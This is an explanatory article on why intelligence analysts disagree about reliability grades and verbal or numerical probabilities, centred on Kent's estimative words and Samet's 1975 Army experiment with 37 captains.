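# Why intelligence analysts still disagree when ratings are given as numerical probabilities

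## What are intelligence ratings, and what were numbers meant to fix?

Intelligence ratings are short codes and phrases that intelligence officers use to tell readers how far to trust a piece of information or how likely an event is. For example, an informant's report may be marked C2, and a forecast may include the word "probably". Since the 1950s, people inside and outside the services have worried that writers and readers interpret these ratings differently. One proposed solution is to use numerical probabilities instead, so that "probably" becomes, say, 75 percent. Governments, armed forces and police act on these judgments, and Dhami (2018), in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, points out that misreading the degree of uncertainty can lead to a bad outcome even when the analysis was good.

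### Grading a report

NATO grades intelligence reports with a two-part system called the Admiralty Code. A letter from A to F rates source reliability, or how far an officer can trust the source, and a digit from 1 to 6 rates information credibility, or how likely the content is to be true. In a draft of NATO's joint intelligence doctrine, A means "completely reliable", B "usually reliable", C "fairly reliable", D "not usually reliable" and E "unreliable", while F means that the officer cannot judge the source. For the content, 1 means "completely credible", 2 "probably true", 3 "possibly true", 4 "doubtful" and 5 "improbable", while 6 means that the officer cannot tell whether it is true.

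C2 means "fairly reliable source, probably true". An officer who writes F has no opinion of the source, rather than a bad one, and 6 likewise means no opinion of whether the information is true. F and 6 are therefore not the lowest ratings, though they come last on their scales.

The US Army of the 1970s used nearly the same scales, though it called the second one "accuracy" and its grade 1 meant "confirmed by other sources". In the Army study *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) had officers translate the grades into probabilities. Samet describes reliability as mainly how often a source's past reports have turned out to be true. Accuracy is the probability that the reported fact is true given everything else the officer knows, including the base rate, or how likely the event was before the report came in. Both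 definitions describe quantities, so replacing the grades with numbers looks like a small step.

The labels fit the definitions loosely, though. Samet questions whether a 1 is always better than a 2, giving the example of a few sources who confirm one another in a highly improbable story. The code also has no rule for weighing the letter against the digit, such as when comparing B3 with C2. NATO tells evaluators to judge the two separately so that a good letter doesn't improve the digit, but anyone who has to act on the report must still combine them. Researchers are still studying how people do this. In *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025), 74 intelligence analysts and 175 non-experts judged information that varied on both scales.

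### Estimating an event

"Rating" can also mean a statement of how likely an event is, which is different from the grade on a report. Suppose an informant reports that a neighboring army has moved bridging equipment up to the border. The C2 grade applies to that report. To judge whether the army will invade this year, an analyst weighs the report together with other evidence, such as photographs, past exercises and the state of the roads. An invasion could be unlikely even if the report is almost certainly true.

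NATO rates the likelihood of events on a separate scale from the letters and digits of the Admiralty Code. The scale has five bands: "highly unlikely" (below 10 percent), "unlikely" (10 to 40), "even chance" (40 to 60), "likely" (60 to 90) and "highly likely" (above 90). Another scale, of high, moderate and low confidence, describes how good the underlying evidence is. Of the three, only the likelihood scale has percentages.

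Both kinds of rating rely on words or phrases that convey likelihood, such as "probable" or "unlikely", which researchers call verbal probability expressions. People have tried to express both kinds as numbers. Officers in Samet's study did this for the grades on reports, and in 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages beside its judgments.

### "A serious possibility"

The classic case against verbal ratings comes from a March 1951 estimate by the US intelligence agencies, which concluded that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which had worked on the text. A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalls answering that he personally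 put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board what odds they had in mind. All of them had agreed to the wording, but their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 at the low end to 80 to 20 at the high end. Kent writes that this shook him perhaps more than the misunderstanding with the State Department, because the Board members had failed to communicate even with each other.

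The answers Kent collected could mean either of two things, and we can't tell which from the question he asked. They may have been different readings of the phrase, which is mostly how Kent saw them. In that case, the members might have agreed about Yugoslavia all along and needed only a better vocabulary. Or they may have been beliefs about Yugoslavia, as Kent's own 65 to 35 was. In that case, the phrase had hidden a real dispute, which numbers would have revealed without settling.

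His remedy was a table. He and a fellow Board member, Max Foster, first chose 11 phrases and attached odds to them, then gave this up because the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. On the second attempt they started from the numbers and kept five bands between certainty and impossibility:

| Chance | Give or take about | Phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 6% | Almost certain |
| 75% | 12% | Probable |
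| 50% | 10% | Chances about even |
| 30% | 10% | Probably not |
| 7% | 5% | Almost certainly not |

"Possible" has no row in the table. Kent wanted to reserve it for matters that were neither certain nor impossible and on which nobody could give odds, so he ruled that writers must never modify it. He meant to abolish phrases like "serious possibility". The table's bands leave small gaps, such as 12 to 20 percent. Kent also lists "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which the table puts at 30 percent, but his note to readers puts "unlikely" at about one chance in four.

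Kent saw the same trouble in the letter-and-digit grades, where "possibly true" sits at 3, in the middle of the scale, as if it meant a middling probability. The people who wanted precision had not agreed on what the words meant. Photo-interpreters used "possible" for roughly what Kent called "probable", and "probable" for roughly what he called "almost certain".

Kent called those who opposed fixed definitions for words of probability "poets", as against "mathematicians" like himself, and admitted that he did not mean the name kindly. The poets thought that writing about speculative matters could convey only a general sense. One of them accused Kent of using artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision. Their best argument was that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, and such readers will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses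 the phrase. Kent granted this and said he deplored it.

It is a strong argument against a codebook, which works only for readers who know it, but a weaker one against printing the number itself. Kent did not go as far as recommending printed numbers. He closed by advising estimators to think in odds and then pick a phrase from the chart. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) quotes a senior intelligence officer who thought in the early 1980s that the poets were dominant again.

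For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey published alongside Kent's essay in 1964, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what percentage each of 41 expressions conveyed. Respondents could also mark an expression as unsuited to any number. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70 percent of respondents came within 10 points of the most frequent answer, and 16 of the 41 expressions passed. "Probably" passed, with 90 percent of analysts close to their most frequent answer of 75. "Possibly" failed, with 53 percent of analysts close to 50. "Serious possibility" also failed, with 49 percent close to the most frequent answer and a range from about 25 to 95. The policy officers tended to choose lower values than the analysts, and the State Department had misread Kent in the same direction.

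So some phrases did more damage than others, and a service that used only the better ones would have avoided much of it. But Wark's test is generous. A 20-point band around "probably" includes both 60 and 80 percent, or odds of 3 to 2 and 4 to 1, and a commander might well act differently on the two. Wark also tested some expressions in sentences from real intelligence documents, with the names changed, and worried that people would answer from what they knew of the subject rather than from what the sentence meant, which is the same ambiguity as in Kent's story.

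### From the rater's belief to the reader's

For example, an officer might read an informant's report, believe there is a 70 percent chance it is true, and rate it 2, "probably true". A commander who sees the 2 might take it to mean 85 percent. That figure is the commander's interpretation, the likelihood that a reader takes a rating to convey, and it is 15 percentage points higher than what the officer believed.

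The officer could instead write "70 percent." Expressing a judgment as a number is called numerical encoding, a term that also covers converting a verbal rating into a number, as Wark's respondents did. The commander then has the officer's own figure to work from, but a second officer given the same report might have believed 45 percent and written that.

Between-rater inconsistency occurs when different people give different values to the same item, such as two officers who rate the same report at 70 and 45 percent. The item can also be a phrase. If one analyst takes "possibly" to mean 20 percent and another takes it to mean 60, they disagree about the meaning of a word rather than about a report. Within-rater inconsistency occurs when one person gives different values to the same item on different occasions or in different tasks, such as an officer who says 70 percent today and 55 percent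 two weeks later without having learned anything new.

Two officers can also rank reports in the same order but give them different probabilities. Suppose one gives three reports 90, 70 and 40 percent, and the other gives them 70, 50 and 20. They have complete rank agreement because the order is the same, but no level agreement because they differ by 20 points on every report. Rank agreement is enough if they only need to decide which lead to pursue first. But if the rule is to act on anything above 60 percent, the first officer sends two reports forward and the second sends one.

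Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the stated things prove true. When a well-calibrated officer says 70 percent, the report turns out to be true about seven times in ten. Two officers can agree and still be poorly calibrated, for example if both say 90 percent about a batch of reports of which half are false. Being comfortable with numbers doesn't guarantee calibration either. In *An Experiment in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Brown (1973) had 31 students at UCLA forecast economic, political and military quantities five months ahead. Almost all of them could answer in probabilities, but the true values tended to fall in the tails of their distributions, among the outcomes they had thought improbable.

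### The case for numbers

For the decade after Kent and Wark, American estimates normally expressed uncertainty in words, according to Marchio in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, but by the early 1970s senior officials were pressing for a change. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, saw high policy as a series of complicated bets and wanted estimates to give him the odds. *Experimental Intelligence Products to Improve the Communication of Uncertainty*, a March 1973 memorandum to Kissinger since released by the CIA, offered him three trial papers, on Sino-Soviet hostilities, Cyprus and a Panama Canal treaty. Other members of his staff had liked the numerical probabilities but found the detailed probability trees "intellectually indigestible". That June, Andrew Marshall, who worked for Kissinger on the quality of intelligence, told the agencies that their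 methods of conveying uncertainty were unsatisfactory and sent them a RAND paper on mostly quantitative alternatives.

RAND, a research institute with close ties to the US military, published a general argument for numbers in the same year. In *Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities for the Reporting of Intelligence*, Brown and Shuford (1973) argued that a numerical probability could express any degree of uncertainty, whether about an event or about the information on it. Their argument therefore covers both kinds of rating. They listed four advantages of using numbers.

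The first advantage of numbers is that a decision-maker can see the probabilities as a chart, graph or table. The second is that numbers are shorter and more precise than their verbal equivalents, which directly addresses the problem with "serious possibility". The third is that numbers can be scored, and the fourth is that they turn attention to events that someone can later confirm. "Tension may well increase" will never be clearly wrong, but an analyst who gives a 70 percent chance that troops will cross the border by December 31 has to set a deadline and say what would count as a crossing.

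Scoring needs a little explanation, because a bad scoring rule rewards bluster. An earlier RAND memorandum, Brown (1970), in *Probabilistic Forecasts and Reproducing Scoring Systems*, deals with rules that give forecasters no incentive to exaggerate or understate. A simple example is the squared error. If a forecaster states probability $p$, the penalty is $(1-p)^2$ when the event happens and $p^2$ when it doesn't. For a forecaster who really believes the probability is $q$, the expected penalty is

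$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2,$$

which is smallest at $p = q$. With a true belief of 70 percent, an honest answer has an expected penalty of 0.21, while claiming 90 percent raises it to 0.25 and claiming certainty to 0.30. Honesty pays, at least on average. Brown warned that in political and military forecasting it might take a great many forecasts to tell the accurate forecasters from the inaccurate ones, and that conflicts of interest could contaminate the scores.

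Brown and Shuford's proposal depended on services motivating and training people to express their uncertainty in numbers. Even then, most of the benefits they promised were in communicating ratings to readers or checking forecasts afterwards. A commander who reads one officer's rating of "70 percent" is less likely to take it to mean 85. But a second officer who looked at the same report and believed the probability was 45 percent still has no reason to write 70. Scores might eventually bring the two officers' ratings closer together, if enough of their reports could be checked. Otherwise, it is unclear whether people who rate in numbers will agree with one another any more than people who rate in words.

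## What did the Army's 1975 experiment find?

In the early 1970s, the US Army was developing computer systems to carry battlefield reports to staff officers, along with the letter-and-digit grade attached to each report. Poor-quality grades would make these systems useless or even harmful, so the Army needed to know what officers took the grades to mean. To find out, Samet, a researcher at the Army Research Institute for the Behavioral and Social Sciences, had intelligence officers translate the grades into probabilities.

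Samet supplied the grades, and the officers said how likely a report with those grades was to be true. The results are therefore about how the officers interpreted grades. They didn't evaluate any reports themselves, so the experiment didn't test how officers would read a report and rate it in numbers from the start.

### Thirty-seven captains

About 60 officers attended each of two sessions, held two weeks apart, but only 49 attended both. Samet excluded 12 of the 49 for one or more "incoherent response patterns", which left 37. The sample of about 60 reported in the Sources and Methods blog post *1975 Experiments Showed Flaws Of A-F, 1-6 Rating System* (2010) is the attendance at one session, not the number of officers in the results.

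The Army report doesn't define an incoherent pattern. It might have meant, for example, giving an unreliable source a higher probability than a reliable one, or writing the same number all the way down a sheet. The rule removed almost a quarter of the people who finished the experiment, and people who contradict themselves are the most likely to break such a rule. The 37 who remained therefore probably look more consistent than the full group would have, and an army using these grades in the field can't leave out a quarter of its officers.

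All 37 participants were captains close to finishing the Military Intelligence Officers Career Course. Sixteen had never used the grades before the course, and the other 21 had used them for six months to four years, with a median of about one year. They averaged 64 percent on a quiz that asked them to fill in missing words from the official labels. The experienced officers averaged 71 percent and the others 55. Before the main tasks, everyone reread the section of the Army's field manual on evaluating information, and they could consult it as they worked. Forgotten definitions are therefore unlikely to explain the differences in their answers.

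The officers did four tasks in both sessions:

- choosing the likelier of two reports with different grades
- guessing one of a report's grades from the other
- giving a probability for each combination of letter and digit
- giving a probability for each letter and each digit alone.

F and 6, which convey no opinion, appeared only in the guessing task.

### What a single grade conveyed

The simplest task was the last one. An officer imagined receiving a report that his camp would be attacked the next day. The report carried one grade, such as a C for the source, and nobody had supplied the other. The officer then wrote down how many chances in 100 there were that the attack would happen. These were the results, with probabilities written as decimals:

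| Grade | Label | Mean | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | .86 | .65 to .99 | .11 |
| B | Usually reliable | .73 | .55 to about .9 | .12 |
| C | Fairly reliable | .57 | .40 to .80 | .15 |
| D | Not usually reliable | .36 | .15 to .70 | .15 |
| E | Unreliable | .18 | .05 to .55 | .15 |
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | .93 | .70 to 1.00 | .09 |
| 2 | Probably true | .79 | .53 to .90 | .10 |
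| 3 | Possibly true | .61 | .40 to .80 | .14 |
| 4 | Doubtfully true | .38 | .15 to .65 | .16 |
| 5 | Improbable | .21 | .03 to .53 | .16 |

(The surviving scan of the Army report blurs 3s and 5s, so a few of the second decimals may be off by .02.)

Officers differed widely in the probabilities they assigned to the same grade, even though the mean probabilities were spaced fairly evenly across each scale. The means for the digits 2 to 5 were close to .80, .60, .40 and .20, and those for the letters were almost as evenly spaced. But "fairly reliable" meant .40 to one officer and .80 to another, and "possibly true" had the same range. If a report of an attack had either grade, one officer would think the attack more likely not to happen, while another would think it four times as likely to happen as not.

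The ranges also overlap across grades that are far apart. At least one officer gave "not usually reliable" (a D) a probability of .70, while another gave "completely reliable" only .65. If the first officer wrote a D to convey his .70, the second would read it as a much lower probability.

The officers diverged more as the grades got worse, with the standard deviation for the digits rising from .09 for a 1 to .16 for a 4 or 5. Part of this is a ceiling effect, because answers near certainty have little room to spread upward. But answers near zero have little room to spread downward, and they still varied widely. Ambiguous wording may also have contributed. An officer who took "unreliable" to mean that the source is usually wrong would conclude that the camp is probably safe, while one who took it to mean that the source's reports carry no information would have to fall back on the base rate.

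Samet didn't give the officers a base rate, which makes the numbers harder to interpret. Two officers could agree on what a C means about a source and still give different probabilities of an attack, because one assumed that attacks were common and the other that they were rare. This is the same ambiguity as in Kent's story. The spread was about the same for letters and digits, which suggests that different assumptions about attacks weren't the main cause, though it doesn't rule them out. If they had been, the letters should have had a wider spread, because the digits grade credibility and are supposed to take the base rate into account already.

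### Same order, different numbers

In another task, the officers filled in a sheet with all 25 combinations of the letters A to E and the digits 1 to 5, again giving the probability that the camp would be attacked as reported. Their answers for a single combination typically spanned more than 40 percentage points. The range was narrowest for A1, from .88 to 1.00, and widest for E1, a confirmed report from an unreliable source, from about .33 to 1.00.

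Samet then compared how the officers had ranked the 25 combinations. A rank correlation is 1 when two people put a set of items in the same order, and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Across all 666 pairs of officers, the mean correlation was .89. The lowest was .46, and some pairs agreed perfectly.

The table of single grades shows how far apart two officers' numbers could be despite such agreement. If one officer gave every letter the lowest number in its range and another gave every letter the highest, they would rank the letters in the same order, but their numbers would differ by at least a third of the probability scale on every letter, and by more than half of it on D. The order comes from the grading scales, which list the grades from best to worst but don't specify how far apart the grades are or where they fall between 0 and 1.

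Some of the .89 was also built into the task. The sheet set out the combinations in a grid, with the letters in order along one side and the digits along the other, so it was easy for the officers to keep their numbers in order. Even officers with opposite priorities would have agreed to some extent. Suppose one ranks reports by digit and uses the letter only to break ties, while another ranks by letter and uses the digit only to break ties. Because each scale has five steps, their rank correlation is

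$$\frac{5+5}{5^2+1^2} = \frac{10}{26} \approx .38.$$

Both put A1 first and E5 last, and they roughly agree on much of what lies between. A correlation of .89 is far above that, so the officers did share a view of which reports were better. The correlation is less impressive, though, because the 25 items had an obvious order.

Samet found the agreement on order encouraging but thought the spread in the numbers cast doubt on whether the grades could communicate specific levels of judgment. The Army's planned computers would have needed numbers as well as an order, because they might have to combine the likelihood of one report with other evidence.

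### How the officers weighed letter against digit

The code has no rule for weighing the letter against the digit, so the officers had to make up their own. Samet tested this by giving them 100 pairs of conflicting reports. In each case, the enemy would definitely attack one of two camps, and the officers had to choose the more likely target. For example, a report graded A3 might say it would be camp X, and another graded C1 might say it would be camp Y. One report in every pair had the better letter and the other had the better digit. There are ten ways to choose two different letters from five and ten ways to choose two different digits from five, which makes 100 pairs.

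The officers followed the digit 72 percent of the time in the first session and 78 percent in the second. Only one of the 37 mostly followed the letter in both sessions.

The probabilities the officers gave for the 25 combinations show the same pattern. Making the digit one step worse lowered the average probability by about .15, compared with about .07 for the letter. Two steps of source reliability therefore had about the same effect as one step of information credibility. For example, A3 and C2 both averaged .74, and B2 and D1 both averaged .81. The officers on average rated C2 as more probable than B3, by .74 to .67.

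Samet also used each officer's probabilities for single letters and digits to predict the same officer's probabilities for the combinations. The digit explained about three times as much of the variation as the letter, and it was the stronger influence for 33 of the 37 officers. When he asked which grade they would rather have if they could see only one, 35 chose the digit, which rates credibility.

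The preference makes sense because readers want to know whether the report is true, and the source's reliability is mostly a means of finding out. If the digit reflected everything else the officer knows, as it is defined to, a reader might not need the letter at all. The officers still adjusted for the letter, which is reasonable if the rater ignored the source when choosing the digit, as the doctrine requires. But if the rater chose a worse digit because the source was bad, a reader who also marks the report down for a bad letter is counting the same fact twice. The grade doesn't show whether the rater took the source into account.

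*A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) builds on this result with a formal system in which the digit sets how strongly an officer first believes a message and the letter then adjusts that belief. But the result may depend on how the question is put. When Kelly and colleagues asked analysts how likely information with various grades was to be accurate, the analysts rated E1 above A5, as Samet's captains would have, but their ratings did not differ significantly between A3 and C1 or between C5 and E3. One possible reason the results differ is that the captains judged a concrete report about an attack, while the analysts saw only the grades.

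### Two scales or one?

According to the field manual, the letter rating a source and the digit rating its information were independent. To test whether officers believed this, Samet described a computer fault that had erased one of a report's two grades. The officers estimated, for example, the probability that the information had been rated 4 given that the source was rated B. They did this for all 36 pairs of grades, first with the digit missing and then with the letter missing.

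Ten of the 37 participants answered one in six every time, treating all six digits as equally likely whatever the source's letter. The other 27 expected the two grades to match. For a source rated C, they thought 3 was the most likely digit, and they thought 2 was likelier than 1 and 4 likelier than 5. When Samet asked at the end of the experiment whether they could judge the letter and the digit independently, 24 said no and 13 said yes.

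The ten officers followed the manual exactly, but their answers are strange as a description of real reports. Raters are supposed to grade the two scales separately, yet the grades can still be correlated, because good sources tend to supply true information. A doctor might measure height and weight on separate instruments and still expect taller patients to be heavier. Samet went further, arguing that when an officer knows only who sent a report, the best estimate of whether it is true is the source's record. He concluded that neither logic nor evidence supported treating the two scales as independent.

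This can also lead readers to disagree about a report even when they define "completely reliable" and "improbable" in exactly the same way. An officer who thinks the scales are independent would see an A5 as an ordinary combination, while one who expects them to match would take it as a sign that something unusual had happened, perhaps that a trusted source had been deceived.

### Did the officers agree with themselves?

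Samet concluded that the officers' numerical interpretations were fairly consistent within individuals but varied widely between them. If this is right, each officer gives a phrase a stable meaning, so that "possibly true" always means, say, 45 percent to one officer. The Army could then find out what each officer means, or give them all the same definitions. But if an officer's own meaning changes from one week to the next, finding out what the officer means now won't show what the same phrase will mean later.

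Some of his evidence does show stability. Officers who mostly followed the digit in the first session's 100 choices tended to do so again two weeks later, with a rank correlation of .74 between the sessions. But this correlation measures how consistently officers weighed the two grades, not what probabilities they attached to them. He judged the stability of the probabilities from the group's average answers, which hardly changed between sessions.

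An unchanged average doesn't show that anyone was consistent. Suppose half of the officers rate C2 at .60 in the first session and .80 in the second, while the other half go from .80 to .60. The group's mean is .70 both times, though every officer's rating has changed by .20.

The Army report contains the figures for a better test, which Samet did not publish. The estimate below is this reference's own calculation from his analysis of variance, a method that divides the variation in a set of numbers by source. It uses the probabilities that each of the 37 officers gave twice for the 25 combinations. The left half of the table below covers differences between officers with their two sessions combined, and the right half covers how officers changed, relative to one another, between sessions. Multiplying a mean square by its degrees of freedom gives a sum of squares, the total variation of that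 kind.

| How officers differed | Degrees of freedom | Mean square, sessions together | Sum of squares | Mean square, change between sessions | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall level of their numbers | 36 | .2525 | 9.09 | .1868 | 6.72 |
| Effect of the letter | 144 | .0386 | 5.56 | .0127 | 1.83 |
| Effect of the digit | 144 | .0701 | 10.09 | .0321 | 4.62 |
| Effect of particular combinations | 576 | .0065 | 3.74 | .0054 | 3.11 |
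| Total | 900 | | 28.5 | | 16.3 |

Dividing each total by 900 gives .0317 for the left half and .0181 for the right. The .0181 is the variance that comes from officers changing their answers between sessions; call it $w$. The .0317 contains that same variance plus twice the variance from stable differences between officers, because each officer answered twice. Call the stable variance $b$. Then

$$b = \frac{.0317 - .0181}{2} = .0068$$

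and the stable share of the total is

$$\frac{b}{b+w} = \frac{.0068}{.0068 + .0181} \approx .27.$$

So lasting differences between officers account for only about a quarter of the variance in their answers to a given combination. The rest comes from officers changing their answers between sessions.

When an officer rated the same combination twice, two weeks apart, the two answers differed almost as much as the answers of two different officers on the same day. The typical gap was about 19 percentage points ($\sqrt{2w}$) for the same officer and about 22 ($\sqrt{2(b+w)}$) for different officers. These are root-mean-square averages, which give extra weight to large gaps.

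In the scan, the mean square for changes in the effect of the digit could be read as either .0321 or .0521. Most of the mean squares in the table can be checked against the F ratios in the Army report, each of which is one mean square divided by another, but that check doesn't settle this one. If it is .0521, the stable share falls to about a fifth, and the officers look even less consistent. The .2525 in the first row has no F ratio to check it against, but reading its 5s as 3s would change the result by only about one percentage point.

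The rows of the table also differ from one another in a revealing way. The same calculation for the first row alone gives

$$\frac{.2525 - .1868}{.2525 + .1868} \approx .15,$$

so an officer who gave generally high numbers in the first session was only slightly more likely than anyone else to give high numbers in the second. A typical officer's average over all 25 combinations moved by about 12 points. The effect of the letter was much steadier, with a stable share of about .50. Officers who were strongly influenced by the source the first time tended to be so the second time, which fits with the .74 correlation in the paired choices. What the captains had, then, was a fairly stable habit of weighing the evidence and a rather unstable sense of what number to put on it.

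This calculation can't show whether most officers changed their answers a little or a few changed them drastically, and those problems call for different remedies. It also applies only to the sheet of 25 combinations, a long and repetitive task, and people may be steadier when they think about one grade at a time. On the other hand, Samet had already removed the 12 officers with incoherent answers, and everyone had the manual both times, which may have made the answers steadier.

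According to Kelly and colleagues, Samet also checked whether officers' choices between pairs of reports matched the probabilities they gave. Suppose an officer said that the camp in the A3 report was more likely to be attacked than the camp in the C1 report. His answers were consistent if he also gave A3 the higher probability, ambiguous if he gave both the same probability, and inconsistent if he gave C1 the higher one. About a third of the cases were ambiguous or inconsistent, and the great majority of officers were inconsistent at least some of the time.

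Not all of that third is serious. People tend to answer in round numbers, so two combinations that an officer finds slightly different may both be rated 75 percent, which would count as ambiguous. Many of the pairs were also close to a tie. For example, A3 and C2 both averaged .74, and B4 and D3 both averaged .48. An officer who reverses a choice like that has made a very small mistake. Still, the comparison requires only that the order stay the same from one task to another, and the officers were better at order than at anything else. They didn't have to remember an answer or keep to the same level for two weeks.

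These results affect how we should interpret the wide range for each grade. If each officer had a fixed meaning for "fairly reliable" that differed from other officers' meanings, the spread from .40 to .80 would be a problem of vocabulary, and an agreed definition might remove most of it. If each officer's own meaning also shifts, a survey of what officers mean by a phrase partly records the number that happened to come to mind that day. An official definition could help with that too, because it would give an officer the same number to return to each time. Correcting for each officer's private definition would not help much, since the correction would soon be out of date.

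### One likelihood in place of two grades

At the start of the experiment, the officers rated the scales, on average, as slightly better than "slightly adequate" for the Army's needs. After seeing how the group had answered in the first session, they lowered this to slightly worse than "slightly adequate". But when asked who or what was responsible for any problems, 31 of the 37 chose the inability of intelligence officers to assess and interpret the ratings correctly, and only 6 blamed the scales.

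Samet disagreed with them. He attributed their view to their training under the existing system, and argued that most of the ambiguity came from using words. He recommended replacing the two grades with a single number, the likelihood that the report is true. The rater would take everything into account, including the source's record, other reports that confirmed or contradicted this one, and the situation on the ground. The Army would still keep a reliability score for each source and update it as reports proved true or false, but mainly to manage the collection of information. The score would also serve as a first estimate when an officer knew nothing about a report except its source.

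A single number would avoid some of the difficulties in the experiment, because readers would no longer have to decide how much weight to give the letter against the digit, or whether the rater had already taken the source into account. But the person writing the report would have to weigh the source and the content instead, and the officers in the experiment had weighed the two grades differently from one another. Readers also wouldn't know how much of the number came from the source and how much from the content, which would matter if, for example, a second report showed that the source had lied.

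A slight majority of the officers, 21 to 16, favored moving to a single scale. If the Army did design such a scale, 18 wanted it to have both words and numbers, 11 wanted only numbers and 8 wanted only words. Samet left the form open, and suggested trying both probabilities and odds and investigating whether verbal labels beside certain values would help.

He also thought that a new scale should allow finer distinctions. The average gap between neighboring grades was .175, which he took as a sign that officers could distinguish more than five levels. That is doubtful, because an officer's answer for the same combination typically moved by 19 points in the two weeks between sessions, about the size of that gap. A scale with finer steps would let officers record smaller differences in judgment, but it would also record more of this inconsistency.

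Samet argued that anyone with a basic grasp of probability would have little room to interpret the statement that the probability of an attack on camp X is .70. He added that a number would mean the same in every NATO language and that computers could use it directly. The experiment didn't test any of these claims, because the officers read only verbal grades.

He was much less sure that raters could reliably assign well-calibrated likelihoods, and wrote that "formidable problems can be expected." He hoped that training with feedback would help, and that a computer might guide raters to the information they needed and help them turn their judgments into unbiased numbers. He wanted the Army to compare any new scale with the old one, in the laboratory and in the field, before adopting it.

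## Did other early experiments agree?

Mostly they did. Between 1964 and 1978, about a dozen other studies looked at how people grade intelligence reports, interpret the grades, or assign numbers to words like "probable". They support Samet's finding that people rank grades in much the same order but attach different numbers to them. Some also covered a step that his experiment left out, deciding what grade a report deserves, and found that officers had trouble with that too.

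Many of the results below come from Samet's summary of earlier work, which usually describes a study in a sentence or two without giving the sample size. The Army's research laboratory also summarized some of its own experiments, and Wark published his survey in full, so those results are easier to judge.

### Choosing a grade

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) studied the grades that officers gave to spot reports, or short messages from the field, during an Army exercise with one of the new computer systems. According to Samet, only 40-odd percent of the reports had grades at all (the scan blurs the second digit). Most of the graded reports had the same grade:

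| Combination | Share of graded reports |
|---|---|
| B2 | 74% |
| A1 | 6% |
| C3, D4, E5 and F6 together | 7% |
| The other 30 combinations together | 13% |

When three out of four reports are graded B2, the grade does little to help a commander decide which ones to believe. The digit also added little to the letter. Even if all the mismatched grades had been Bs, 74 out of every 87 Bs, or 85 percent, would have come with a 2. Most of the captains in 1975 also expected the grades to match, but much less often. On average, they put the chance that a B would come with a 2 at little more than one in five.

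Such lopsided grading can make officers look more consistent than they are. Suppose two officers graded the same reports without reading them, and each wrote B2 on a random 74 percent. They would both write B2 on $.74^2 \approx .55$ of the reports, so they would agree more than half the time.

But perhaps most of the reports deserved a B2. Ringel, Baker and colleagues (1969) wrote in *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems* that scenarios for Army exercises rarely included ambiguous or deliberately deceptive information. If the planners made nearly every message plausible and true, "usually reliable, probably true" was a fair description. To tell careful grading from habit, we would need to know what grade each report should have received.

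In a follow-up, Baker and Mace compared grades given by officers taking an intelligence course with the school's own solution for each report. Their grades differed from the school's about 15 percent of the time on source reliability and 49 percent on accuracy, the Army's term for information credibility. The school's solution was only its instructors' opinion, so a different grade wasn't necessarily a mistake. But officers who differed from the school that often can't have agreed with one another very well either.

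We can estimate how often two officers would agree by supposing that all the reports were equally hard and that the officers worked independently. Both would choose the school's digit $.51^2 \approx .26$ of the time, and both would choose some other digit $.49^2 \approx .24$ of the time. They would therefore agree on between 26 and 50 percent of the reports, depending on how often those other digits matched. The same calculation for the letter gives about 72 to 75 percent. If some reports were easier than others, agreement would be higher, because officers would tend to match the school on the same reports.

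The captains in 1975 relied much more on the digit than on the letter. This is a problem for the code because readers seem to give more weight to the grade that officers find harder to assign.

The labels may have caused some of the disagreement. Ringel and colleagues described reliability as a one-dimensional scale and accuracy as a complex scale with several dimensions. On the accuracy scale, for example, a 1 means that other sources have confirmed the report, while a 5 means that its content is improbable. An officer could share the school's opinion of a report and still choose a different digit, and writing a probability instead would remove that kind of disagreement. But an officer who thought a report was probably true when the school thought it doubtful would still have disagreed when using probabilities. The 49 percent includes both kinds of disagreement, and Samet's summary doesn't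 separate them.

The Army also tried to help officers choose a grade by giving them flow charts of yes-or-no questions. Ringel and colleagues described two such charts. One followed the field manual, and the other included suggestions from teachers at the intelligence school in Oberammergau, Germany. Officers who used the charts were no faster and no more accurate than officers who didn't. This seems to be the same experiment as Baker and Mace's follow-up, since Samet mentions that a flow diagram made no difference there either.

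The laboratory concluded that an intelligence officer in the field had no time for such a rating system, even with a chart. It based this partly on the opinions of teachers and students, gathered through conversations and questionnaires. The lack of improvement is more informative, because it suggests that officers weren't simply forgetting a step in the procedure. However, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. In a similar test of a different job aid, the same field branch had only 14 participants, half of whom used the aid.

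### One opinion of a report, or several

If officers form one overall opinion of a report and express it twice, once as a letter and once as a digit, the two grades will nearly always match. Two Army studies tested how many separate judgments people make. *The structure of combat intelligence ratings* (Miron, Patten and Halpin, 1978) was the first. The Army printed it three years after Samet's report, but the work ran from November 1972 to January 1974.

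According to the Army Research Institute's *Abstracts of ARI Research Publications, FY 1978* (1980), 21 trained and 34 untrained intelligence personnel rated 40 reports on 50 scales, including the standard scales for reliability and accuracy. The researchers then analyzed how the scales were related. If reports rated high on one scale are nearly always rated high on another, the two scales probably measure the same opinion. The participants did not distinguish between reliability and accuracy. They judged reports on three broader qualities, which the researchers tentatively called accuracy, relevance and directness.

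Halpin, Moses and Johnson (1978), in *A validation of the structure of combat intelligence ratings*, repeated the exercise with two groups of 28 captains. One group rated 40 messages from the Battle of the Bulge, and the other rated 40 from an invented conflict. The two groups' results did not differ significantly. Truth was again one of the main qualities, and the other combined relevance, importance and threat. Directness was no longer a main quality, so the study only partly confirmed the three-part structure.

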